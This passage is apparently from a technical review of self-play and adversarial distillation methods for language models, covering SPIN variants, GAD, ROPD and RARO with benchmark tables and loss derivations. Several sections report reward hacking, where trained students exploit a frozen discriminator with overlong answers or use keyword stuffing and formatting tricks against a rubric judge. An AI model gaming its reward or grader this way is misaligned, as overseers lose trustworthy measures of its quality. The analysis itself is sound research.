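SPACE improved in every round with both models. About half of the gain with Mistral-7B came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (37.68 to 46.02) and IFEval (23.63 to 35.90). Another baseline, S-SimPO, uses the average log-probability per token in place of the log-ratio. It appears to recover in its last round with Mistral-7B only because its MMLU-Pro score jumps from 30.01 to 39.40, which looks like a mistake in the table.

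With Zephyr-7B, SPACE's advantage over SPIN is much smaller, at 0.21 points in iteration 2. On the six original leaderboard benchmarks, SPACE gained 4.3 points in five rounds, whereas Chen and colleagues' own run of SPIN gained 5.0 in four. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the evaluation software versions and starting checkpoints may differ. Still, SPIN with its original schedule may do about as well as SPACE on this model. *SPACE* doesn't vary SPIN's $\lambda$, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the new loss and how much from an effectively larger coefficient.

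The researchers also varied the number of generated answers per reference answer. With three, the Mistral average at iteration 0 was 51.25, up from 50.18 with one. By iteration 2 both averages were 51.83, and the GSM8K score was lower with three (41.39 against 45.55). Seven generated answers did no better than three, and raised the time for a round from 4 hours to more than 18 on eight H100 chips. So too few generated answers can't have been the main limit on SPACE in later rounds. It might have been more useful to try more reference answers per prompt, but the dataset has only one.

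Fresh answers did matter. With longer training on the answers from iteration 0, the score levelled off below that of iteration 1, as Chen and colleagues had found with SPIN.

### T-SPIN: keeping the first model's answers

T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before training. The model must rank the reference answer above its recent answer, and its recent answer above the initial one:

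$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\lambda\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\lambda\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\lambda\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\lambda\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The paper writes $\alpha$ for $\lambda$ and sets it to 1. The weight $\beta$ is 0 in iteration 0, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards. The comparison with $y_0$ is meant to provide a signal even when $y$ and $y'$ have become hard to tell apart.

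T-SPIN replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which removes the previous model from the denominators. The researchers removed it because, at iteration 1 of SPIN, reference answers had higher rewards than generated answers but lower probabilities. They call this a misalignment, since a model samples answers by their probability and not by their reward. But a model that had matched the reference author would on average give both kinds of answer the same log-probability. T-SPIN's model always gives the reference answers a higher probability, so it has not matched the author either.

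Removing the denominators also has a cost that the paper doesn't discuss. Applying the reasoning behind SPIN's Theorem 5.4 to the first term alone gives, for an exact round,

$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If the model already matches the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the exact solution makes every string equally likely. In the two-answer example with $\lambda=1$, the model would alternate forever between 0.5 and the correct 0.8. Real training starts from the previous model and stops long before reaching the exact solution, so T-SPIN must stay steady because it makes few updates, not because of its loss.

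The $\beta$ term compares the current model's answers with the initial model's, much as Sun and van der Schaar's classifier does. It therefore extends whatever change training has already made, even after the model has matched the author, so it doesn't restore the target.

The benchmark results are nevertheless good. The table shows the Zephyr-7B averages on this paper's ten benchmarks, which differ from those in *SPACE*.

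| Iteration | SPIN | T-SPIN without the $y_0$ term | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 0 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 1 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 2 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 3 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 4 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

The middle column is the best available test of the vanishing-gap explanation. Without the $y_0$ term, T-SPIN's loss, like SPIN's, depends only on a gap and is constant for identical answers, yet the average score did not fall in the later rounds. The $y_0$ term still added about 1.7 points by the end. It also steadied GSM8K, which swung between 29.89 and 41.71 without the term but stayed within 0.1 points of 40.7 from iteration 1 onwards with it. Keeping the $y_0$ term but putting the previous model back into the denominators lowered the average in every round.

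More than half of T-SPIN's total gain with Zephyr-7B came from IFEval, where the score rose from 2.76 to 31.08. The starting score is suspiciously low for a chat model, since Mistral-7B, the base model it was tuned from, scored 23.63. The evaluation may have used a prompt format different from the one Zephyr was trained on, in which case part of the gain came from learning the format.

Plain SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat examples scored 42.01 with Zephyr-7B and 44.17 with Mistral-7B, and SPIN never reached either score. T-SPIN ended at 43.47 and 45.02, respectively, with a quarter of the reference answers, though it made far more passes over them. When both methods used the same 50,000 examples, Zephyr-7B scored 40.65 after SFT and 42.56 after two rounds of T-SPIN.

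### Training against a mixture of past models

The earliest of the three repairs, $\alpha$-SPIN, keeps SPIN's pairwise loss and changes the models used with it. SPIN's official code draws its negatives evenly from the two latest models. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, by Alami and colleagues, extends this to the last $h$ models. With unlimited $h$, the method becomes fictitious play, a scheme from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. At iteration 3, for instance, each of the three earlier models then supplies a third of the negatives.

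They also add a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. The loss keeps its form, but the model in its denominators is now a weighted blend of the previous and initial models:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives SPIN, and $\alpha=0$ keeps the initial model in the denominators throughout, as DPO usually does.

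The experiments used Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, again with UltraChat as the reference text. Each round trained only a small set of added weights for four epochs. Alami and colleagues compared $\alpha$-SPIN with the official version of SPIN, using two past models in both, and found that the KL penalty helped on some tasks. They also compared using two past models with using one, and concluded that the mixture was necessary. Fictitious play looked promising from the third iteration. The mixture result matters most for the later reruns, which seem to have taken negatives only from the latest model.

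When the negatives come evenly from the last two models and the denominators contain only the latest, an exact calculation shows that small errors near the target still shrink to zero only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. This is the same threshold as for ordinary SPIN, so the calculation does not explain why a mixture would help. The benefit may come from having twice as many negatives, or from penalizing again behaviors the model had already dropped. The mixture may also reduce cycling, though past opponents did not help ScratchGAN.

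The KL penalty has a clearer effect and a clearer drawback. In the two-answer example with $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, exact rounds settle at 0.72 instead of the author's 0.8, because the penalty keeps pulling the model towards its initial 0.5. At $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty would not prevent overshooting, since each round would multiply the error by −9.5, compared with −9 without the penalty.

Alami and colleagues point out that the standard recipe is inconsistent, because the negatives come from a mixture but the denominators use only the latest model. In $\alpha$-SPIN, they tried to fix this by sampling negatives from the same blend that appears in the denominators. There is no simple way to sample text from such a blend, so they trained another model to approximate it and concluded that this step needed more work.

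## Generative adversarial distillation from a stronger model

SPIN and its repairs build the judge into the language model and train on stored pairs of answers, so the opponent changes only a few times in a run. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), developed at Microsoft Research, returns to the design of the text GANs. A separate discriminator scores the generator's latest answers, reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise those scores, and both networks change after every batch. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training is stable and beats SFT for models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. If this is right, text GANs may have failed because their generators were weak rather than because adversarial training is unsuited to text.

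### How GAD trains the student

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to behave like a larger model, the teacher. If the teacher's weights are public, the student can learn from the probability the teacher assigns to every token. But companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text, so the standard method is SFT on that text, also called sequence-level knowledge distillation. During SFT the student only continues text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) trains the student on its own answers without needing the teacher to grade them.

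The discriminator $D$ starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the last token's hidden state into a single score for the whole answer. For each prompt $x$ there is one teacher answer $y$, and the student samples a group of $N=8$ answers $y'_1,\dots,y'_N$. The discriminator then minimises a Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the group:

$$L_D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y)-D(x,y'_i)\big)$$

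This is the first term of APO's loss, without the human comparisons. The ideal score is again the log-density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean.

Ye and colleagues use $D(x,y')$ as the student's reward, so the size of the teacher's lead doesn't matter. If the student instead tried to raise $L_D$, its training signal would vanish as the teacher's lead grew, as it does under the original GAN loss. GRPO also rescales the score differences within each group, so a discriminator that easily recognises the student's answers can still train the student, provided it ranks those answers usefully against each other.

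Training begins with one warmup epoch, in which the student trains on the teacher's answers with SFT while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's. Two adversarial epochs follow. For each batch of 256 prompts, the student samples answers, the discriminator scores them, GRPO updates the student, and the Bradley–Terry loss updates the discriminator on the same answers. The KL penalty has a coefficient of only 0.001, so most of the protection against reward hacking has to come from updating the discriminator.

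### The experiment with GPT-5-Chat

The 200,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a collection of requests that people typed to chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat wrote all the reference text. The students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, all already trained to follow instructions.

For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote its own answer, then graded that answer and the student's out of 10. The reported score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's own answer gets 8, an increase from 47.5 to 48.9 means the student's grade rose from about 7.2 to 7.7. The table gives scores on 500 held-out chat prompts and average scores over three other test sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna.

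| Student | Chat, before | Chat, SFT | Chat, GAD | Others, before | Others, SFT | Others, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

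GAD beat SFT in every case. Its lead with the Llama students was larger on the three other test sets, where SFT barely improved the Qwen students. People also compared answers from three of the students trained with GAD against answers from SFT and from the student before distillation. In almost all comparisons, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

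Ye and colleagues conclude that the 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but GPT-4o's grades barely separated the two models before distillation. The teacher scored 51.7 on the chat prompts and 49.8 on the others, and the student scored 50.0 and 49.5, so the grades can't show that distillation closed the gap between them. After distillation, the student scored higher than the teacher, so the grades must also reflect something other than resemblance to the teacher.

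The two methods trained for the same number of epochs, but GAD used more compute because it samples eight answers per prompt and trains a second network. Distilling the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 chips.

### Keeping the two networks balanced

Like text GANs, GAD needs a discriminator that is neither too weak nor too strong. The table shows what happened when Ye and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time.

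| Student and version | Chat | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B, GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B, GAD without student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B, GAD without discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B, GAD with a 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B, GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B, GAD with cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B, GAD with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

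When the student skipped its warmup, its early answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator easily told them apart. This mild case of discriminator dominance lowered the scores, though they stayed above those of SFT. Skipping the discriminator's warmup lowered them further, to slightly below SFT. Yu and colleagues similarly found that SeqGAN's rewards became misleading when the discriminator fell behind. A larger discriminator didn't help, and it lowered the 3B student's score by about a point. These are single runs, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

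The cross-entropy loss from the original GAN classifies each answer separately. Replacing it with the pairwise loss improved GAD, whereas SPACE improved on SPIN by making the opposite change. This may be because the two methods use the score differently. In SPACE, an answer's score is the change in its log-probability, so its absolute level matters. In GAD, GRPO discards the absolute level, so a discriminator trained with cross-entropy has to learn something that the student never uses.

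### A frozen discriminator and an updated one

Ye and colleagues also compared a frozen discriminator with one updated throughout training, a comparison missing from the APO experiments. For the frozen version, they gave a student one epoch of SFT, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward to train the student with GRPO. After around 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers average 329 tokens on the chat prompts. They saw no sign of reward hacking with the updated discriminator.

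The result makes sense because the frozen discriminator was never trained on such long answers from the student, so it had not learned to score them low. An updated discriminator trains on them as negative examples in the same batch. APO kept each reward model fixed for about 500 updates, longer than the frozen discriminator lasted here, but it also trained on human comparisons and used methods that kept the student closer to its starting point. A stronger KL penalty, the usual protection when the reward model is frozen, might have delayed the failure here too. The experiment therefore supports updating the discriminator when the KL penalty is light, but it doesn't show that a frozen one must fail.

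The stability of GAD itself is less certain. Ye and colleagues describe it as stable over "thousands of training steps", but two epochs at their batch size contain only about 1,560 adversarial updates. They saved the model every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. Choosing by score favours a method whose results fluctuate. If 31 equally good checkpoints had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.6 points better than it was. The actual advantage is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent and the same rule was applied to SFT. But the length condition also excludes checkpoints with the symptom that revealed reward hacking in the frozen run.

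Even the selected checkpoints write long answers. The table gives the average number of tokens on the chat prompts.

| Student | Before | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Ye and colleagues' claim that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution is roughly true on SelfInst and Vicuna. On the chat prompts, however, GAD lengthened the answers by 11% to 36%, although the teacher's average length was close to the students' original averages. A student that matched its teacher would not have lengthened its answers this much. The discriminator may have scored long answers somewhat too highly, as the frozen discriminator did to an extreme degree.

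The extra length may also have raised the scores, since GPT-4o graded under instructions to consider the level of detail. Compared with SFT, the Qwen students' answers grew most in length and their scores rose by 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the Llama students' scores rose by 0.5 or 0.6. Five models are too few to separate length from quality, and people may like detailed answers for good reasons. The SFT student also shares more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student does. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT memorises wording while GAD learns overall style, but longer answers would lower the overlap anyway.

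Reruns by a separate group support the basic gain of GAD over SFT. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for students of 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained for one warmup epoch and one adversarial epoch. The reference text came from GPT-5-Chat or ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0, and a Qwen model graded the responses. GAD outscored SFT in 37 of 40 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved students of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. For Qwen2.5-3B on the chat prompts, GAD led by 1.4 points, the same as in the original experiment.

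### Groups with nearly equal scores

Cui and colleagues also identified a conflict between the discriminator's loss and GRPO. The loss rewards the discriminator for scoring the teacher's answer above the student's answers, but GRPO learns only from the differences among the student's answers. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's two answers both score 0, the loss is 0.127. If the student's answers instead score 1 and −1, their average is the same but the loss is 0.181. By Jensen's inequality, the loss for a given average is lowest when all the student's answers score the same, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from.

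The ideal score is still the log-density ratio, which differs between answers unless the student has matched the teacher, so the argument does not imply that training drives all the scores together. It holds the average score fixed, whereas a discriminator that detects a real difference from the teacher usually also scores student answers differently depending on how much of that difference they show.

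The measurements suggest that the problem is limited. Over 1,500 steps with Qwen2.5-3B, about 8.5% of groups were nearly flat, meaning that the spread of their discriminator scores was less than 0.15 times the spread across all answers at that step. The share was almost the same early, midway and late in training, so the signal didn't fade as it did in text GANs. In the flat groups, however, GRPO may be amplifying little more than discriminator noise. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, doubling the number of answers per prompt only reduced the share of flat groups from 8.0% to 6.8%, and doubling the number of prompts per batch left it almost unchanged at 7.9%. Large batches were the most useful remedy for ScratchGAN's noisy updates, but they can't help when the discriminator gives all the answers in a group nearly the same score.

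Cui and colleagues propose a two-part fix. The first part is an extra discriminator loss that pulls each group's sorted scores towards evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution. The second raises the standardised scores to the power 1.5 before GRPO uses them, which enlarges the differences between the best and worst answers. Together they raised Qwen2.5-3B's chat score from 48.4 to 50.2. But the extra loss alone lowered it to 47.5 after one adversarial epoch, even though it is the part meant to prevent flat groups. After a second epoch, the extra loss alone scored 49.6, against 48.5 for GAD. Since over 90% of groups were already not flat, much of the benefit probably comes from how the fix reshapes ordinary groups. This reshaping also carries a risk, because the loss pushes scores towards a fixed spread even when the answers are about equally good.

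### Stored answers for the discriminator

Updating the discriminator prevents the student from exploiting an outdated one, but training it only on fresh answers can make it forget what it learned from earlier ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta AI, 2026) describes the reward in GAD as a moving target. The ideal score compares the teacher's probabilities with those of whichever model wrote the negative examples, so every update to the student changes what the discriminator should learn. If the student stops making a certain mistake, the discriminator no longer trains on it, which could start cycling because the student may still be able to make that mistake.

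Their remedy is to replay recent comparisons when training the discriminator. A pool holds 4,096 of these, each with the prompt, the teacher's answer and a student answer. Once the pool has enough entries, half of each discriminator batch comes from it and half from the current student. The stored comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator's training takes no more compute. GRPO still uses only fresh answers, so the pool can affect the student only through the discriminator's scores.

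Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the current student 20%. If the negatives come only from the current student, the ideal score of A exceeds that of B by $\log 16\approx 2.77$. If earlier students gave each kind half the time, an equal mixture of old and new negatives contains 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The reward therefore responds less to the student's latest shift.

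In this example, however, GRPO would cancel the difference. With only two kinds of answer, the advantages depend on how many of each are in the group, and not on the gap between their scores. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the pool affects the student only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which takes at least three kinds of answer. Suppose the teacher gives correct answers 80% of the time, invented facts 10% and refusals 10%. Earlier students gave 50%, 45% and 5%, and the current student has swung to 50%, 5% and 45%. The ideal scores are then:

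| Kind of answer | Fresh negatives only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Invented facts | 0.69 | −0.92 |
| Refusal | −1.50 | −0.92 |

When only the student's latest answers are used as negatives, invented facts get the highest score because the student now produces them less often than the teacher does. A large update would then make the student invent facts more often again. Keeping earlier answers in the pool of negatives holds the score for invented facts down until those answers have been replaced.

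The stored answers that provide this stability also make the reward partly out of date. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition and don't measure whether it holds in training.

The experiments trained two students on the roughly 192,000 GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD, using three paired random seeds for each student. Three language models graded the results on the same scale, where 50 means equal to the reference answer. The table shows averages over the same four test sets.

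| Student and grader | SFT | GAD | GAD with stored negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, graded by Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graded by Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graded by Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded by Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded by Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graded by Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

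Stored negatives added 1.0 to 2.0 points, and the change was positive for every combination of student, grader and test set. Ma and colleagues point out that these 24 results are not independent, because they share prompts and reference answers. The table also provides a check on the original GAD result. For Qwen2.5-7B, GAD's lead over SFT ranges from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the grader, so with two of the graders the stored negatives added more than the adversarial phase had.

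The researchers also measured the discriminator's accuracy, or how often it scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the student, before each of 748 updates in one run. With plain GAD, accuracy averaged 89% and fell below 50% six times, reaching a low of 41%. With stored negatives, it averaged 90% and fell below 50% once, to 46%. GAD's student kept improving even though the discriminator was right about 90% of the time, which is good evidence that high discriminator accuracy need not stop learning under GRPO.

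When accuracy falls below 50%, the discriminator rates the student's answers above the teacher's more than half the time. Such dips could be brief episodes of reward hacking that the next updates correct, which would make the process less smooth than Ye and colleagues suggest. They could also come from a noisy update to the discriminator. Each student produces its own negatives, so the figures depend on both the student and the discriminator. They also come from only one run of each method.

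The pool covers only about 16 steps, or 2% of the adversarial phase. It can dampen quick swings, but it no longer holds examples of a trick that the student stopped using 100 steps earlier. Detecting slower cycling would require the test described in the first section, using answers stored throughout training. Ma and colleagues ran the final discriminators of both methods on a common set of answers, but only to compare their scores. The discriminators' rankings of the answers had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool changed the reward to some extent. Ma and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the change caused the better results.

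### Distillation without a trained discriminator

Two rival methods avoid the balancing problem by dropping the discriminator. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider adversarial training unnecessary for this kind of distillation. They collect one answer per prompt from the student before any training, train it briefly with SFT, and then run DPO with the teacher's answers as preferred and the stored ones as rejected. They report that this method matches or beats GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, trains ten times as fast, and uses 27% less peak memory.

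SODA is close to a single round of SPIN, except that the negatives come from the model before SFT and the denominators contain the model after it. The reasoning behind SPIN's Theorem 5.4 implies that an exact solution at $\beta=1$ would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,p_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the original student. If SFT had already matched the teacher, this would overshoot to $p_{\text{teacher}}^2/\pi_0$. SODA may therefore gain partly by exaggerating the differences between teacher and student. If its results hold up, much of GAD's benefit over SFT comes from having negative examples at all, rather than from updating them at every step.

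*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator's single score with written criteria. In its method, rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD), a language model called the rubricator reads four teacher answers and eight current student answers to the same prompt. It then writes 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, that target what the teacher does well and the student does badly. A verifier checks each student answer against the criteria without being told which model wrote it. The answer's reward for GRPO is the share of the total weight it earns.

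In one example, the problem is to find when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024, which it never is because it is always odd. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but missed the parity argument. It met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. Another gave a guess after an invented derivation and earned 5 points, for a reward of 0.23. A judge that gave only an overall score rated the two answers 0.70 and 0.55.

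In the main experiments, GPT-5.2-chat was the teacher, rubricator and verifier, and Qwen3-4B was the student. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, when the student answers without a long chain of reasoning.

| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 24.2 |
| GAD's discriminator | 27.5 |
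| ROPD with one teacher answer | 47.1 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 60.8 |
| Criteria written from teacher answers alone | 61.4 |
| Criteria written from student answers alone | 62.3 |
| Overall score from GPT-5.2-chat, no criteria | 62.5 |
| Full ROPD | 65.0 |

ROPD beats GAD by 37.5 points, but having GPT-5.2-chat give each student answer an overall score accounts for 35 of them. Most of the advantage comes from using a much stronger model to grade the student's answers during training. GAD uses the teacher only to write reference answers beforehand, while ROPD calls it throughout training, at an estimated total cost of about $1,500 per run. Grading by criteria adds a smaller benefit of 2 to 3 points on each of four mathematics tests.

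Surprisingly, using one teacher answer gives a far worse result than using none. Criteria drawn from a single solution can penalise other valid solutions, a problem FormulaSPIN also found with correct spreadsheet formulas. GAD also has just one reference answer per prompt.

Hong and colleagues suggest that GAD did badly because the student starts far from the teacher in mathematics, so the discriminator separates them easily and gives the student's answers nearly identical scores. They do not report the discriminator's accuracy or the spread of its scores. A simpler explanation is that GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of a student that solves only a quarter of these problems, so it may detect the teacher's style but not which answers are right. When the student was allowed a long chain of reasoning, it started at 70.4%, and GAD raised this to 70.7% and ROPD to 75.4%.

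Since ROPD never trains its judge, the judge can't forget what it learned earlier, but the student can still exploit it. Hong and colleagues report formatting tricks and keyword stuffing in under 2% of answers, mostly early in training. A heavily weighted criterion on the final answer limits the reward for such tricks. Hong and colleagues also checked whether the student lost abilities it had gained. At the end of training, it failed 6% of the criteria it had met at an early checkpoint, compared with 16% for a student trained on the token probabilities of an open teacher.

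Their analysis raises a question about GAD's target as well as its discriminator. When correct and incorrect answers from students trained with ROPD were paired, the teacher gave the correct one a higher average log-probability per token only 35% of the time. For the untrained student's answers, the figure was 66%. The teacher's probabilities were therefore informative at first, but became misleading as the student found correct solutions that the teacher would have written differently. GAD's ideal score compares the teacher's probability for an answer with the student's, so even a perfect discriminator might penalise some of those solutions.

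## A reasoning critic that compares expert and model answers

GAD's discriminator gives a whole answer a single score without working through the problem, and it barely improved the student on competition mathematics. A judge that did the calculation first might be more useful. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) introduces such a judge in a method called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). The judge, called the critic, receives a question and two unlabelled answers, one from the expert and one from the model in training (the policy). It writes out its reasoning, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

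RARO is meant for tasks that lack a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Two of its three test tasks do have one, which allows a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning but also makes the critic's job easier.

### From maximum likelihood to a game

A reasoning model writes a trace $z$ before its answer $a$ to a question $q$. The probability that it gives the expert's answer is therefore a sum over every trace that could lead there:

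$$\pi_\theta(a\mid q)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z,a\mid q)$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute. SFT on the bare answers avoids it by training the model to answer without reasoning first.

Cai and colleagues look instead for a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$ whose best policy makes the expert's answers likely. With a KL penalty, that policy has the closed form from the first section, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi/\beta)/Z$, so its log-likelihood on an expert answer is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r_\phi/\beta-\log Z$. Changing the reward affects only the last two terms. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the average derivative of $r_\phi/\beta$ over the policy's own answers, and so

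$$\nabla_\phi L=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

The likelihood rises when the reward goes up on expert answers and down on the policy's. This is the same game as APO's, but without the human comparisons. Finding the best policy for each new reward would take a full training run, so the algorithm uses the current policy as an approximation.

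In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy", and the reward is the probability that it chooses "expert". The gradient above then becomes the REINFORCE update for a critic that gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". GRPO can train both the critic and the policy, and the critic can reason at length because its reward depends only on its final label.

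Rewarding a critic for correct labels changes its optimal output. A discriminator trained with cross-entropy does best by outputting the log-density ratio, whereas a critic rewarded for each correct label should always name the likelier author. It therefore gives the same label to an answer the expert writes 1.1 times as often as the policy and to one the expert writes 100 times as often. This label shows the policy which way to move but not how far. Once the expert and the policy write an answer equally often, both labels have an expected reward of 0.5 and the critic's choice becomes arbitrary.

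Cai and colleagues saw unstable training with this version, so they switched to comparing pairs. The likelihood argument doesn't cover pairs or ties, which are practical additions supported only by the experiments.

### What a tie is worth

On the two mathematical tasks, the payoffs are as follows.

| Critic's verdict | Critic earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
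| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the critic's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns it an average reward of $p$. A tie earns it 0.55, so the critic does better with a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. When the critic can't tell the two answers apart, its guess gives the policy a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. A tie always gives the policy 0.6.

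The tie option matters because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean of its group. RARO samples 16 answers per question. Suppose 4 match the expert's answer and the critic correctly rejects the other 12, which get a reward of 0. If the critic calls the 4 matches ties, each gets a reward of 0.6 and the group's mean is 0.15, so every correct answer gets an advantage of +0.45 and every wrong one −0.15. If the critic has to guess instead, about 2 of the 4 matches get a reward of 1 and the other 2 get 0. The mean is then 0.125, and two correct answers get an advantage of −0.125, the same as the wrong answers.

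Allowing ties removes noise, but it can also remove the training signal. The policy and critic receive a combined reward of 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict. If the critic always declares a tie, every answer receives 0.6 and every verdict receives 0.55. All advantages are then zero for both roles, so the rewards can't move training out of this state. Training avoids it only while the critic can receive more than 0.55 by choosing between the answers.

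The exact tie rewards seem not to matter much. Cai and colleagues tried critic tie rewards from 0.52 to 0.60 and policy tie rewards from 0.2 to 0.6 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, and validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%.

### One model in two roles

Because the policy and the critic share their weights, RARO needs only one model in memory and updates both roles in the same batch. Their losses are weighted equally on Countdown, but on DeepMath the critic's loss has eight times the weight of the policy's.

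Half of the critic's comparisons come from the current batch and half from a replay buffer, so that it can still detect tricks the policy used earlier. The buffer keeps every answer the policy has generated since training began, whereas the pool that stabilized GAD held only recent comparisons.

RARO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Cai and colleagues found to introduce bias. A group with nearly equal rewards therefore produces a small update instead of a full-sized one. Like GAD, RARO uses a light KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

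### Three tasks and their experts

The word "expert" refers to a different author in each experiment.

| Task | Who wrote the expert answers | Who checks the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine four integers to make 24 | GPT-5, which also failed on some puzzles that were then discarded | A program, on 1,024 puzzles |
| DeepMath: mathematics with a short final answer | People and DeepSeek-R1, which had to agree | A program, on 635 problems |
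| Poetry: write a poem for a prompt | Poets published by the Poetry Foundation | GPT-5, on 256 prompts |

Most DeepMath questions began as discussions on Math StackExchange. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMath-103K*, had GPT-4o rewrite them as questions with a single answer. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each question three times, and they kept the question only if all three final answers matched one another and the original answer, if there was one. RARO trains on these final answers but not on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For poetry, people wrote the poems, and GPT-5 then wrote prompts to match them.

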